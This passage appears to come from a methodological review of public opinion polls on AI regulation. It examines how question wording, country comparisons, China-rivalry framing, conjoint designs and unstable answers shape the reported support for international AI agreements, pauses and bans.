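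International coordination was also the least popular of 15 measures that the AI Policy Institute charted by party. It got 55% among Democrats, one point below their next lowest, government testing for national security risks, and 49% among Republicans, 12 points below their next lowest. The international element seems to reduce support mainly among Republicans. The question also warned that China might continue without restrictions, which may have put off more Republicans than Democrats.

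The treaty on autonomous weapons had no such party gap, with 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats in favour. The subject probably helped, because the treaty concerns weapons that fire on targets without human control, and people already know of treaties against particular weapons, such as landmines. It would not affect chatbots or the companies that make them. Respondents also answered after a briefing and arguments from both sides, and 60% to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing.

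The 74% covers two proposals, a treaty and an agency to enforce it. Someone who wanted the treaty but distrusted international agencies had to accept or reject both. Respondents also favoured only the US "working to create" a treaty, and a person can support negotiations but later reject the result. Support was 81% when the university asked in March 2024.

### Accepting several regulators or choosing one

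Gillespie and colleagues had people rate five possible regulators separately. International law came first with 76%, followed by joint regulation by industry, government and regulators (71%), the national government or existing regulators (69%), the industry that uses or develops AI (65%) and a dedicated independent regulator (64%).

These shares add up to 345%, so the average respondent agreed with about three and a half of the five. At least 41% wanted both international law and regulation by the industry (76 + 65 − 100). Someone arguing for self-regulation could truthfully report that about two-thirds of people in 47 countries think the industry should regulate AI.

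The ratings do show that most people who support international rules would accept them in addition to national ones, not only as a replacement. Since 76% agreed with international law and 69% with regulation by their own government, at least 45% agreed with both (76 + 69 − 100). At most 31% wanted international law without also accepting their government as a regulator.

The wording also presupposes that somebody should regulate AI. In a separate question, 70% agreed that AI regulation was needed, fewer than the 76% who thought international law should provide it. In India, only 48% said regulation was needed, but at least 60% agreed with regulation through international law, since no country's figure was below 60%. So at least 12% of Indian respondents agreed with international regulation without agreeing that regulation was needed. Some may have meant that if anyone regulates AI, it should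 be an international body. Others may simply have agreed with one statement after another.

When people can choose only one body, a much smaller share choose an international one. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by RAND, a research organisation, in March and April 2025. The survey asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

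"None of the above" was the most popular answer, so fewer than half of respondents must have chosen the multinational partnership. Among people who named a type of organisation, the two leading choices were the multinational partnership and the public-private partnership, which together drew more than half.

This doesn't contradict the 76%, since people can accept several regulators and still trust one most. The two questions also asked about different roles. One was about operating AI systems, as a research laboratory would, and the other was about setting rules for others. Many people who want international rules might not want an international organisation to operate AI systems itself.

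The phrase "multinational partnership" could also mislead, since "a multinational" usually means a large company, but most people who chose it probably had some kind of public oversight in mind. If many had imagined a consortium of companies, they should have resembled the people who chose private firms, but the two groups differed in how important they thought it was to monitor advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues modelled how each choice varied with that importance, rated on a ten-point scale. Each extra point raised the odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%.

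When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, the top answer was international scientific organisations. This is weak evidence of support for international regulation, because a scientific organisation cannot make law. Around half of adults favoured either international or independent scientific organisations, so respondents may have liked the word "scientific" more than "international".

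### What a prohibition on superintelligence would require

The Future of Life Institute also organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes the statement, which says the prohibition should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In its press release, the institute supported the call with a poll that it said showed public buy-in to be sorely lacking.

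The 64% in the table come from that poll. Their answer matches the statement's first condition fairly well but doesn't cover the second. The 64% therefore include people who would allow development as soon as scientists agreed it was safe, whereas the statement also requires public support.

Neither the statement nor the poll result mentions a treaty or a country. Taken literally, "should not be developed" applies everywhere, but an American could easily have answered with American companies in mind. The 64% shows that most adults did not want superhuman AI built under present conditions, but not how many would support the international inspections that a worldwide prohibition would probably need.

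If a government adopted the statement as policy, somebody would have to decide, most likely with a survey, when there was enough public buy-in to meet the second condition. The choice of question would then help determine whether the prohibition ended. With results as far apart as the 63% and 21% for AIPI's temporary ban, a government could argue for keeping such a ban or for lifting it.

### Does the word "global" change the answer?

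Two statements in the 2023 AIMS supplement come close to testing this question. Anthis and colleagues report that, among people with an opinion, 62.9% agreed with "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" and 64.4% agreed with a statement supporting "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train such systems.

A global ban is a far bigger undertaking than a national one because it would need the consent of rival governments and a way to check that they complied. If respondents had thought about this, one might expect the word "global" to change the result noticeably. The simplest explanation for the near-equal figures is that people reacted to "ban" and "smarter than humans" and paid little attention to the rest.

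They could also have noticed the word and thought it changed nothing. The first statement doesn't limit the ban to the United States, so a careful reader could take it to apply everywhere.

Or the word may have had two effects that cancelled out. Some people may prefer a global ban because it would stop companies from moving abroad, while others may like it less because it would give foreigners a say in American policy. Asking about data centres instead of AI development could also have raised or lowered support. A ban on large buildings sounds easier to enforce than a ban on research, but it could prevent harmless uses of those buildings too.

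The two bans had similar total support, but not necessarily from the same people. If everyone had an opinion on both statements, at least 27% agreed with both, but as many as 36% could have agreed only with the first. Researchers could check this with the published dataset. The margin of error on the 1.5-point difference is at most about 5 points, so the word "global" could have lowered support by three points or raised it by six without the survey detecting it.

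Three other statements in the supplement also proposed a "global ban", according to the list of questions published by Pauketat and colleagues. Among people with an opinion, 69% supported a global ban on sentience in AI, 71% one on AI-enhanced humans and 72% one on robot-human hybrids. All four global bans had more support than the one ban that wasn't described as global. These results don't show that the word "global" raises support, since people may find hybrids more disturbing than clever software, but they do show that large majorities can support a ban described as global.

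A proper test would randomly assign respondents to one of four questions, asking whether they support a ban on AI development or on data centres, either "in the United States" or "in every country". Local data centres are now unpopular, so researchers would also have to account for respondents who might support a global ban just to keep large ones out of their own area.

### A statement that almost nobody rejects

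The least demanding statement, that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", doesn't mention regulation. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reports that 91% agreed with it in a survey of 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries in January and February 2023.

Few people seem likely to disagree with the statement, because it doesn't specify who should manage AI or what they should do, and it mentions no drawbacks. An executive who opposes every AI law could agree, believing that companies already manage their products carefully, and so could a campaigner for a worldwide ban. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this kind of question "invites consent".

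They argue that the change over time is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. In the United States, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023. But the share who answered "I don't know" fell by six points over the same period, so disagreement can only have fallen by about two. The increase therefore came mostly from fewer people being unsure. The share who "totally agree" rose more, from 52% to 71%.

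The 91% is useful as an upper limit because it shows roughly how many people agree with a cautious statement about AI when agreeing commits them to nothing. AIPI's 2026 poll came close to that limit, with 86% agreeing that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The poll didn't say what the switch would do or who would control it, so the high result may partly reflect how little the question gave people to object to.

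### Comparing countries

Statements that nearly everyone agrees with also leave little room for differences between countries to appear. In Europe, 92% of respondents agreed that AI needs careful management, as did 91% in the United States. In the Melbourne study, support for international law ranged from 60% to 86% across the 47 countries, but some of that range may not reflect differences of opinion.

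Translation is one problem. French, for example, can translate "regulation" as *réglementation*, which suggests written rules, or as *régulation*, which can mean any way of keeping a system under control and is easier to agree with. Professional translators worked on the careful-management survey, and other speakers of the languages checked the translations. This should catch mistakes, but it can't provide an exact equivalent where a language has none.

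People in some countries may also agree with statements more readily than people in others, or use the ends of a scale more often. The Melbourne results give some reason to suspect this. In countries the researchers class as emerging economies, 55% thought current rules and safeguards were adequate, compared with 37% in advanced economies, and 38% agreed that there was already too much regulation, compared with 20%. A stronger tendency to agree would raise both figures.

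A tendency to agree with every statement can't fully explain the Indian answers, though, because India had the lowest share of people who agreed that regulation was needed. Many Indians seem to have been content with the rules they had.

International law was the most popular of the five regulators in most countries. This ranking is more reliable than comparisons of percentages between countries, because a general habit of agreeing should raise all the answers within a country by a similar amount and leave their order unchanged.

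People may rank international law first for different reasons. In 13 countries, including the United States, Italy and Japan, between 50% and 67% of respondents had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. In Norway, India, China and three other countries, between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence. Someone in Italy may support international law because it would bypass the Italian government, while someone in China may support it because they expect their government to help write it.

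The word "international" can also mean different things to different respondents. Someone in the European Union might think of the EU's AI Act, which already applies across member countries, while an American might think of the United Nations. Most people may have had nothing so specific in mind, since 83% across the 47 countries were unaware of any law or policy that applied to AI in their own country.

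The samples can also create differences. Online panels tend to miss poorer people, especially in countries where many have no internet access. In the Melbourne study, 54% of people with high incomes said AI regulation was needed, compared with 72% to 75% of people in other income groups, so a panel with too many rich members would understate the demand for it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) notes that the differences between advanced and emerging economies remained after adjusting for age and education, but it doesn't mention an adjustment for income.

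In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues found general public support for the international governance of AI, but most of their evidence came from North America and Europe, and they advise against applying this finding elsewhere. Researchers could compare countries more easily by describing the same agreement in each one, including its members, its inspectors and the penalties for breaking it, though foreign inspectors would still be more welcome in some countries than in others.

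## Does support depend on what other countries do?

Most questions about slowing or pausing AI leave out what other countries would do. One respondent may picture the United States stopping while China carries on, and another every country stopping at once. Either pause would give Americans some time to write laws. But if the United States paused alone, it could lose ground to China, and a company elsewhere could still build the system people fear. In a joint pause, no country would have to lose its place, but someone would have to negotiate the agreement and check that members comply.

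Some people's answers depend on whether they picture one country acting alone or an international agreement. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes conservative men who worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. A poll on "a pause" would probably count these men as opponents if they pictured the United States acting alone and as supporters if they pictured a treaty. Message testing can't show how common their view is.

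Suppose that of 100 American voters, 45 would support a pause in AI development whatever China did, 25 would support it only if China paused too, and 30 would oppose it either way. Support would be 45% for a pause by the United States alone and 70% for a joint one. If the question didn't mention other countries, support could fall anywhere between 45% and 70%, depending on what those 25 people assumed about China. A split-ballot experiment with all three wordings would show which situation people tend to assume.

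### Arguments about an arms race

An experiment from 2018 tested how arguments about rivalry affect opinion. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 US adults through YouGov. Everyone read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group of about 500 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size each read one further message:

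- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a senior security official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not fully control, with accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
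- The common-humanity message gave the same warning word for word, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then judged two statements. One said the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

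| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on the statement about investment. Zhang and Dafoe write that it decreased agreement by 27%, but in their table agreement fell by three percentage points and disagreement rose by six. The 27% is probably the relative drop in the average score rather than a change in percentage points. If "strongly agree" counts as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, the average among people with a view fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or by roughly 30%.

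No message clearly changed support for cooperation. The largest differences from the control group were about three points, and the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is about six points.

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the trade-off between policies. Many respondents apparently saw no conflict between more military investment and cooperation with China. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* to the study gives the correlation between support for the two as −0.05, so people who wanted more military investment were almost as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. The strongest correlation was −0.12, among those who had read the war-risk message.

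That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the messages explained that military investment could make cooperation less likely. The two warnings offer a little indirect support. Musk and Hawking described the same dangers, but only Musk blamed the competition itself, and only his warning lowered support for investment. People may also have reacted differently to the two men.

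The control group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning China changes people's answers. This could also explain why the nationalist message had so little effect, since everyone already knew that China was investing billions. Both statements also concern military AI, where falling behind may seem more dangerous than it does with chatbots.

### Where Americans expected cooperation

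The same survey asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on the five issues in the table. Each person judged three of them. The remaining respondents put the chance at 40–60% or didn't know.

| Issue | Chance above 60% | Chance below 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 28% | 32% |
| Preventing AI cyberattacks | 25% | 37% |
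| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 23% | 37% |
| Guaranteeing a good living standard for workers who lose jobs to automation | 19% | 44% |
| Preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 18% | 45% |

On every issue, more people were pessimistic than optimistic, though the difference was slight for safety, where the average estimate was 48%. Surveillance had the lowest average, 40%, which did not surprise Zhang and Dafoe, given the two countries' different positions on human rights.

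A person can support a treaty against autonomous weapons, as 74% did in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, and still doubt that China would sign one. But such doubts can affect how people read a question about slowing AI. Someone who thinks China will never agree may take "an international pause" to mean a pause by everyone except China.

### Caution against staying ahead

In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Balara reports that majorities in every group chose careful development, though men, Republicans and voters aged 65 or over were more likely than women, Democrats and voters under 30 to choose rapid advancement.

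This is good evidence against the claim that people stop supporting caution as soon as somebody mentions China, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a Chinese lead. In Balara's description, the careful option came with a benefit and no drawback, so a voter could choose it and still expect the United States to stay ahead.

The 8 in 10 also includes people with only a slight preference. On the same poll's questions about President Trump's handling of the economy, tariffs and other issues, Fox News (2025) recorded no more than 1% of voters as not knowing. If the AI question had similarly few such answers, nearly everyone picked a side. About a quarter of the voters answered online, where Fox notes that the wording may differ slightly from what interviewers read out by telephone.

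Two polls from 2026 did mention the risk of falling behind. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. Even with that warning, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The Politico Poll of September was less favorable to advocates of slowing. According to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.

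Mentioning the downside therefore seems to reduce support for restraint, perhaps by a lot, but not eliminate it. The word "slow" may also matter, since Politico asked about slowing AI and Change Research asked about stricter rules. Because the polls used different samples, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the mention of China, the rest of the wording, or the months between the polls.

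Summaries of such questions can also make the trade-off sound harsher than it was. Swartz writes that in March 2025 most voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters in that survey wanted strict rules even if these might slow innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules, which were described as good for competitiveness. If both articles describe the same question, voters had to infer that strict rules would make companies less competitive.

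Most people in the March survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow down China's AI development. A voter with that view could tell another pollster that AI development should slow down but mean mainly China's.

### Is there a lead to lose?

A question about "ceding the lead" implies that the United States is ahead in AI. In June 2026, only 12% of US adults thought their country was more advanced in AI than China, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 36% thought China was ahead, 18% called the two countries equal, and 33% were not sure. For someone who thinks China already leads, slowing down means falling further behind, which could seem worse than losing a lead, or could seem to matter less because the race is already lost.

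Pollsters also ask how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI, and the answer scale affects how much the public appears to care. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. In the RAND survey from spring 2025, Sargent and colleagues found that 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group to the 43% gives 77%, so the two surveys may have found similar opinions.

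These ratings don't show what people would give up to stay ahead, because a person can want both guardrails and a lead. Only a question that makes people choose between the two shows which they put first. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said this about competing with China, so at least a quarter must have said it about both. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers. More people in that poll supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology.

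Wanting to lead doesn't necessarily mean rejecting cooperation. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 or over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the Fox poll of May 2026, Balara found that voters aged 65 or over favoured coordinating with other countries by 54% to 45%, while those under 30 were evenly divided. The age groups in that poll were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that older people, who care more about leading, are less willing to coordinate.

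### How a conjoint experiment works

An AI agreement has many features, and a separate wording for every combination would need a huge number of groups. Researchers often use a conjoint experiment instead. They show each respondent two proposals whose features a computer has combined at random, and ask which one the person prefers. An invented pair for an agreement to slow AI could look like this:

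| Feature | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that slow down | United States and its allies | United States and China |
| Checks | none | foreign inspectors |
| Expected cost | none | new medicines arrive a year later |

If somebody prefers B, the reason could be China's participation, the inspectors or both. But other respondents see agreements with only one of these features. Over thousands of pairs, proposals with and without inspectors have the same mix of other features on average, so a difference in how often people choose them must come from the inspectors.

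Suppose proposals with and without inspectors each appear 1,000 times, and respondents choose those with inspectors 560 times and those without 440 times. These shares, 56% and 44%, are called marginal means. Respondents have to choose one proposal from each pair, so the marginal means could still be 56% and 44% if everybody disliked both proposals. They therefore don't measure how many people support an agreement with inspectors, and researchers usually ask people to rate each proposal as well.

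### What people prefer in an AI agreement

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

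Safety mattered most. Its marginal mean was 12 points higher than that for innovation, while the difference between international and national rules was about 3 points. These gaps understate the preferences slightly. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so that aim was chosen once and rejected once whichever proposal people picked. Only the other 57% of pairs can produce a gap, so the gap in those pairs was 12 / 0.57, or 21 points. People therefore chose safety over innovation by about 61% to 39%. By the same calculation, they chose international over national rules by about 53% to 47%.

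The small preference for international rules appeared in only five of the seven countries. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The American result agrees with the near-even split in the Fox poll of May 2026. On average across the seven countries, respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so people who don't prefer international rules may not oppose them.

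The phrase "international level" also doesn't specify which countries would take part in regulation. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, came closer to testing whether participation affects support. Its conjoint experiment surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China in summer 2024. It varied how many of the world's 195 countries joined an agreement (40, 80, 120 or 160), who led the drafting, how the rules were enforced and which problem they addressed.

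Broad participation increased support for an agreement the most. This suggests that many people care whether other countries take part, perhaps because they expect a broad agreement to work better or think it fairer. Respondents also preferred the United Nations to lead the drafting rather than the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together, and they liked agreements with some means of enforcement.

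For slowing advanced AI, which countries join an agreement may matter more than how many do. An agreement among 160 countries could leave out China, while one between only the United States and China would cover two of the leading developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats both countries' membership as essential. Gallego and colleagues varied whether China led the drafting, but not whether it joined.

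Neither experiment included the cost of an agreement or a limit on the speed of AI development, and neither varied verification separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement is the response to a detected violation. A treaty with severe penalties but no inspections might not reassure anyone, because a country that cheated in secret would escape them.

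Verification probably matters a great deal for an agreement between rivals. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* compared surveys from the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. People who supported international cooperation trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival. If a question describes a joint pause without saying how anyone would check it, supporters of cooperation may picture both countries keeping their word, while more distrustful respondents may picture the United States stopping and China carrying on in secret.

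## Do people have an opinion before they are asked?

Few voters have had to decide whether an international agency should inspect large AI systems. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), voters read about such an agency before being asked whether they favoured working towards a treaty to create it. Only 0.5% refused to answer or said they didn't know.

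Some of those answers may be pseudo-opinions, given by people who had no view until they were asked. Elsey and Moss raised this worry about their own 2023 questions, including the one on a six-month pause, because the subject was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

### Three theories of where answers come from

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews, although the totals hardly moved. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind should have made them match less well. On the most obscure issue, the government's role in housing and electric power, Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions and nearly everyone else answered more or less at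 random. Researchers came to call such answers non-attitudes.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that an unstable survey answer can still reflect what a person thinks. In their account, most people hold conflicting considerations that they have never had to reconcile, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone can therefore sincerely favour a pause in AI development in March and oppose it in July. When Zaller and Feldman asked people what they were thinking about as they answered, many mentioned reasons on both sides, and those people gave less stable answers.

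Others hold that general attitudes are real even when people know nothing about the policy. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse had found came from vague questions. On this view, a person who can't name an AI law may still have a settled wish for caution, and can apply it to a proposal they have just heard of.

The theories lead to different expectations for AI polls:

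| Theory | The same person asked twice | After reading an article | Questions on policy details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | many switch sides at random while totals hold steady | people who know little move a lot, but not for long | many answers, with little pattern |
| Mixed considerations | ambivalent people waver and one-sided people don't | answers move towards the article, then partly back | answers follow whatever the question mentions |
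| General attitudes | answers vary in strength more than in direction | support gets stronger or weaker but seldom reverses | "not sure", or an answer in line with the general attitude |

All three could be right about different people, so the useful question is how many people each one fits.

### A law that did not exist

In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested how readily people invent an opinion. Interviewers asked Cincinnati-area residents whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. There was no such act, but about a third of respondents agreed or disagreed. The interviewers first asked other randomly chosen groups whether they had an opinion on the matter, and fewer than one in ten people in those groups then agreed or disagreed.

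This kind of question is called a filter. Schuman and Presser found that, on real issues, a filter typically moved about a fifth of respondents into "no opinion" and usually left the balance between the two sides about the same.

Even answers about an imaginary law can have a pattern. In 1995 the Washington Post asked about the same act, but told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it and others that Republicans in Congress did. More people then gave an opinion, and Democrats and Republicans tended to divide according to who they thought wanted the repeal. Although they had no view of the act, they already had a view of Clinton that could shape their answers.

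AI is much better known than the Public Affairs Act. In summer 2026, 76% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and 5% had heard nothing. In the center's spring survey, only 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33% were not sure on the more detailed question of whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, the figures were 1% and 42%.

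This is roughly what one would expect if people have a general attitude but know little about the details. The gap would be weaker evidence of that if the questionnaire displayed "not sure" for only one of the two questions. The 1% is also suspiciously low, since 22% of the same sample had heard little or nothing about AI. If a filter had moved 20% of the summer respondents into "no opinion" and left the balance among the others unchanged, the 68% who said the government had done too little would have fallen to 54%, a much smaller majority.

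### What a steady total can hide

Most surveys that track opinion on AI, including AIMS, interview new people each time. *Support for AI Development* (Jason Jones, 2024; updated June 2026) describes a survey that recruits 11 new people on Prolific every day. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. The average fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. It seems to have risen slowly until about April 2025 and fallen since.

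A trend like this doesn't rule out non-attitudes, because random answers largely cancel out and a minority with real opinions can move the average. But Jones also found that support for AI rose by about 0.2 points for each extra point on an 11-point scale of willingness to take risks, a difference of about two points between the least and most willing. If three-quarters of the sample had answered at random, the remaining quarter would have to differ by about eight points to produce that gap, and the support scale spans only six. So a good many people must have been answering from their own outlook, unless the pattern comes from people who pick high numbers on every scale.

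Only a panel, which interviews the same people more than once, can show whether individuals answer consistently. The most recent evidence comes from the Annenberg panel of 1,241 adults. Between spring and summer 2026, the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%. The center does not report the correlation between people's first and second answers to this question, but its margin of error allows a rough estimate of how many people changed their answer.

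Count each person as +1 if they moved into the "too little" group, −1 if they moved out of it, and 0 if they did neither. Among panel members the average change, m, was 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +7.1. The standard error is therefore 3.7 / 1.96, or 1.89 points. If s is the share who switched in either direction, the variance of these scores is s − m². Using the survey's design effect of 1.67 gives

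s = 1,241 × 0.0189² / 1.67 + 0.034² = 0.27

So about 27% of the panel switched, roughly 15% into the group and 12% out of it, although the total moved by only two or three points. The design effect for changes may differ from the one for the whole survey. A value of 1.3 would put the share who switched at 34%, and a value of 2 would put it at 22%. Many of these switches were probably small steps from "too little" to "about the right amount".

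If the two answers had been unrelated, about 44% of people would have switched. Well under 44% did, but still too many to call the answers consistent. On the harshest reading, based on Converse's theory, some people never change their answer and everyone else chooses between "too little" and the other answers as if by coin flip. Those people would switch half the time, so they would have to be 53% of the public to explain the switching. About 27% of the public would then say "too little" by chance, leaving 40% who firmly believe it and about 7% who firmly don't. Even on this reading, people with a real opinion overwhelmingly think the government has done too little, but 40% of adults firmly hold that view, instead of 68%.

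That is probably too harsh, because it treats everyone who learned something in those four months as if they had answered at random. The same calculation for local data centres shows a real change in opinion. About 26% switched there too, but some 19% moved into opposition and only 7% moved out. People had obvious reasons to reconsider. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* mentions protests in dozens of states, and pauses on permits for large data centres in New York and Texas.

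### Are opinions on AI unusually unstable?

The Annenberg panel's correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country is close to its correlation of 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's impact were almost as consistent as reports of behaviour, though behaviour also changes. The 0.64 somewhat overstates consistency because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 panel members. The others had presumably answered "not sure" at least once, and they are the people most likely to have no opinion.

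Long-standing political questions provide another comparison. The General Social Survey, an academic survey, has asked Americans many of the same questions for decades. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports how consistently people answered some of these questions two weeks apart, alongside reliability estimates from the survey's own panels.

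| Subject | Correlation after two weeks | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Public spending | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gender and family | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Race and immigration | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The correlation between answers in two interviews is the reliability of the question multiplied by the stability of the underlying attitude. If the question about AI's impact is as reliable as the ones on public spending, its correlation of 0.64 after four months would mean that the underlying attitudes hardly changed. The two-week figures come from a different type of correlation that tends to run higher, so the reliabilities are the fairer comparison. By that standard, opinions on AI look about as solid as opinions on public spending or immigration, and few people would say that Americans have no attitude to immigration.

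Older evidence comes from *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), which analysed a probability panel of 1,205 adults who answered in March and September 2020. Three questions measured support for developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. People who were one point apart on the combined five-point scale in March were still about half a point apart in September, after adjusting for party, education and other traits. Both surveys took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when most people had much less information on which to base an opinion.

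In March the researchers had also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half mentioned robots, computers or something similarly neutral. Another 13% mentioned a danger, such as machines taking over, and 9% mentioned progress. The people who thought of danger were about a quarter of a point less supportive of AI, and those who thought of progress were 0.4 points more supportive, as Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts. But one thought per person can't show whether people were ambivalent, and someone may think of the Terminator because they already dislike AI.

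### Articles that moved the answers

If people construct their answers from whatever is in their minds, giving them an article to read first should change those answers. A single sentence had very little effect in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a sentence about AI improving lives, and 55% after one about dangers and the end of humanity.

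Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave randomly chosen Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the risk article described problems such as surveillance and machine errors. A control group read only a definition of AI. The analysis included 829 people who read the benefits article, 877 who read the risk article and 1,330 in the control group.

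Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used shorter texts in a study of 2,142 people from Prolific, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the negative one compared AI's electricity consumption with that of whole countries. Half the readers of each text were told that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from the news, but the stated source made almost no difference. The table gives each change from the control group, with its share of the scale's full length in brackets.

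| Experiment | What people judged | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles | support for further AI development | +0.24 (4%) | −0.67 (11%) |
| Mock news articles | importance of federal regulation | no clear effect | +0.21 (4%) |
| Mock news articles | whether scientists should understand all problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 (5%) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 (10%) | −29.4 (15%) |
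| Brodeur and colleagues | stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (2%) | +5.4 (3%) |

In both experiments, views on regulation moved much less than the beliefs or feelings that the text was about. Readers of the negative environmental text became much more pessimistic about AI and the environment, but their support for regulation rose only from about 42 to 47 on a scale from −100 to 100. After the positive text it was about 37, still clearly in favour. That drop was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages. Average support was fairly high whatever people had read, which is easier to explain if most of them already favoured rules in general.

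There are two reasons to be cautious about the mock-article results. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group faced no such test, so some of the difference could come from removing impatient people from only two of the three groups. The published text also gives the same pair of numbers, +0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

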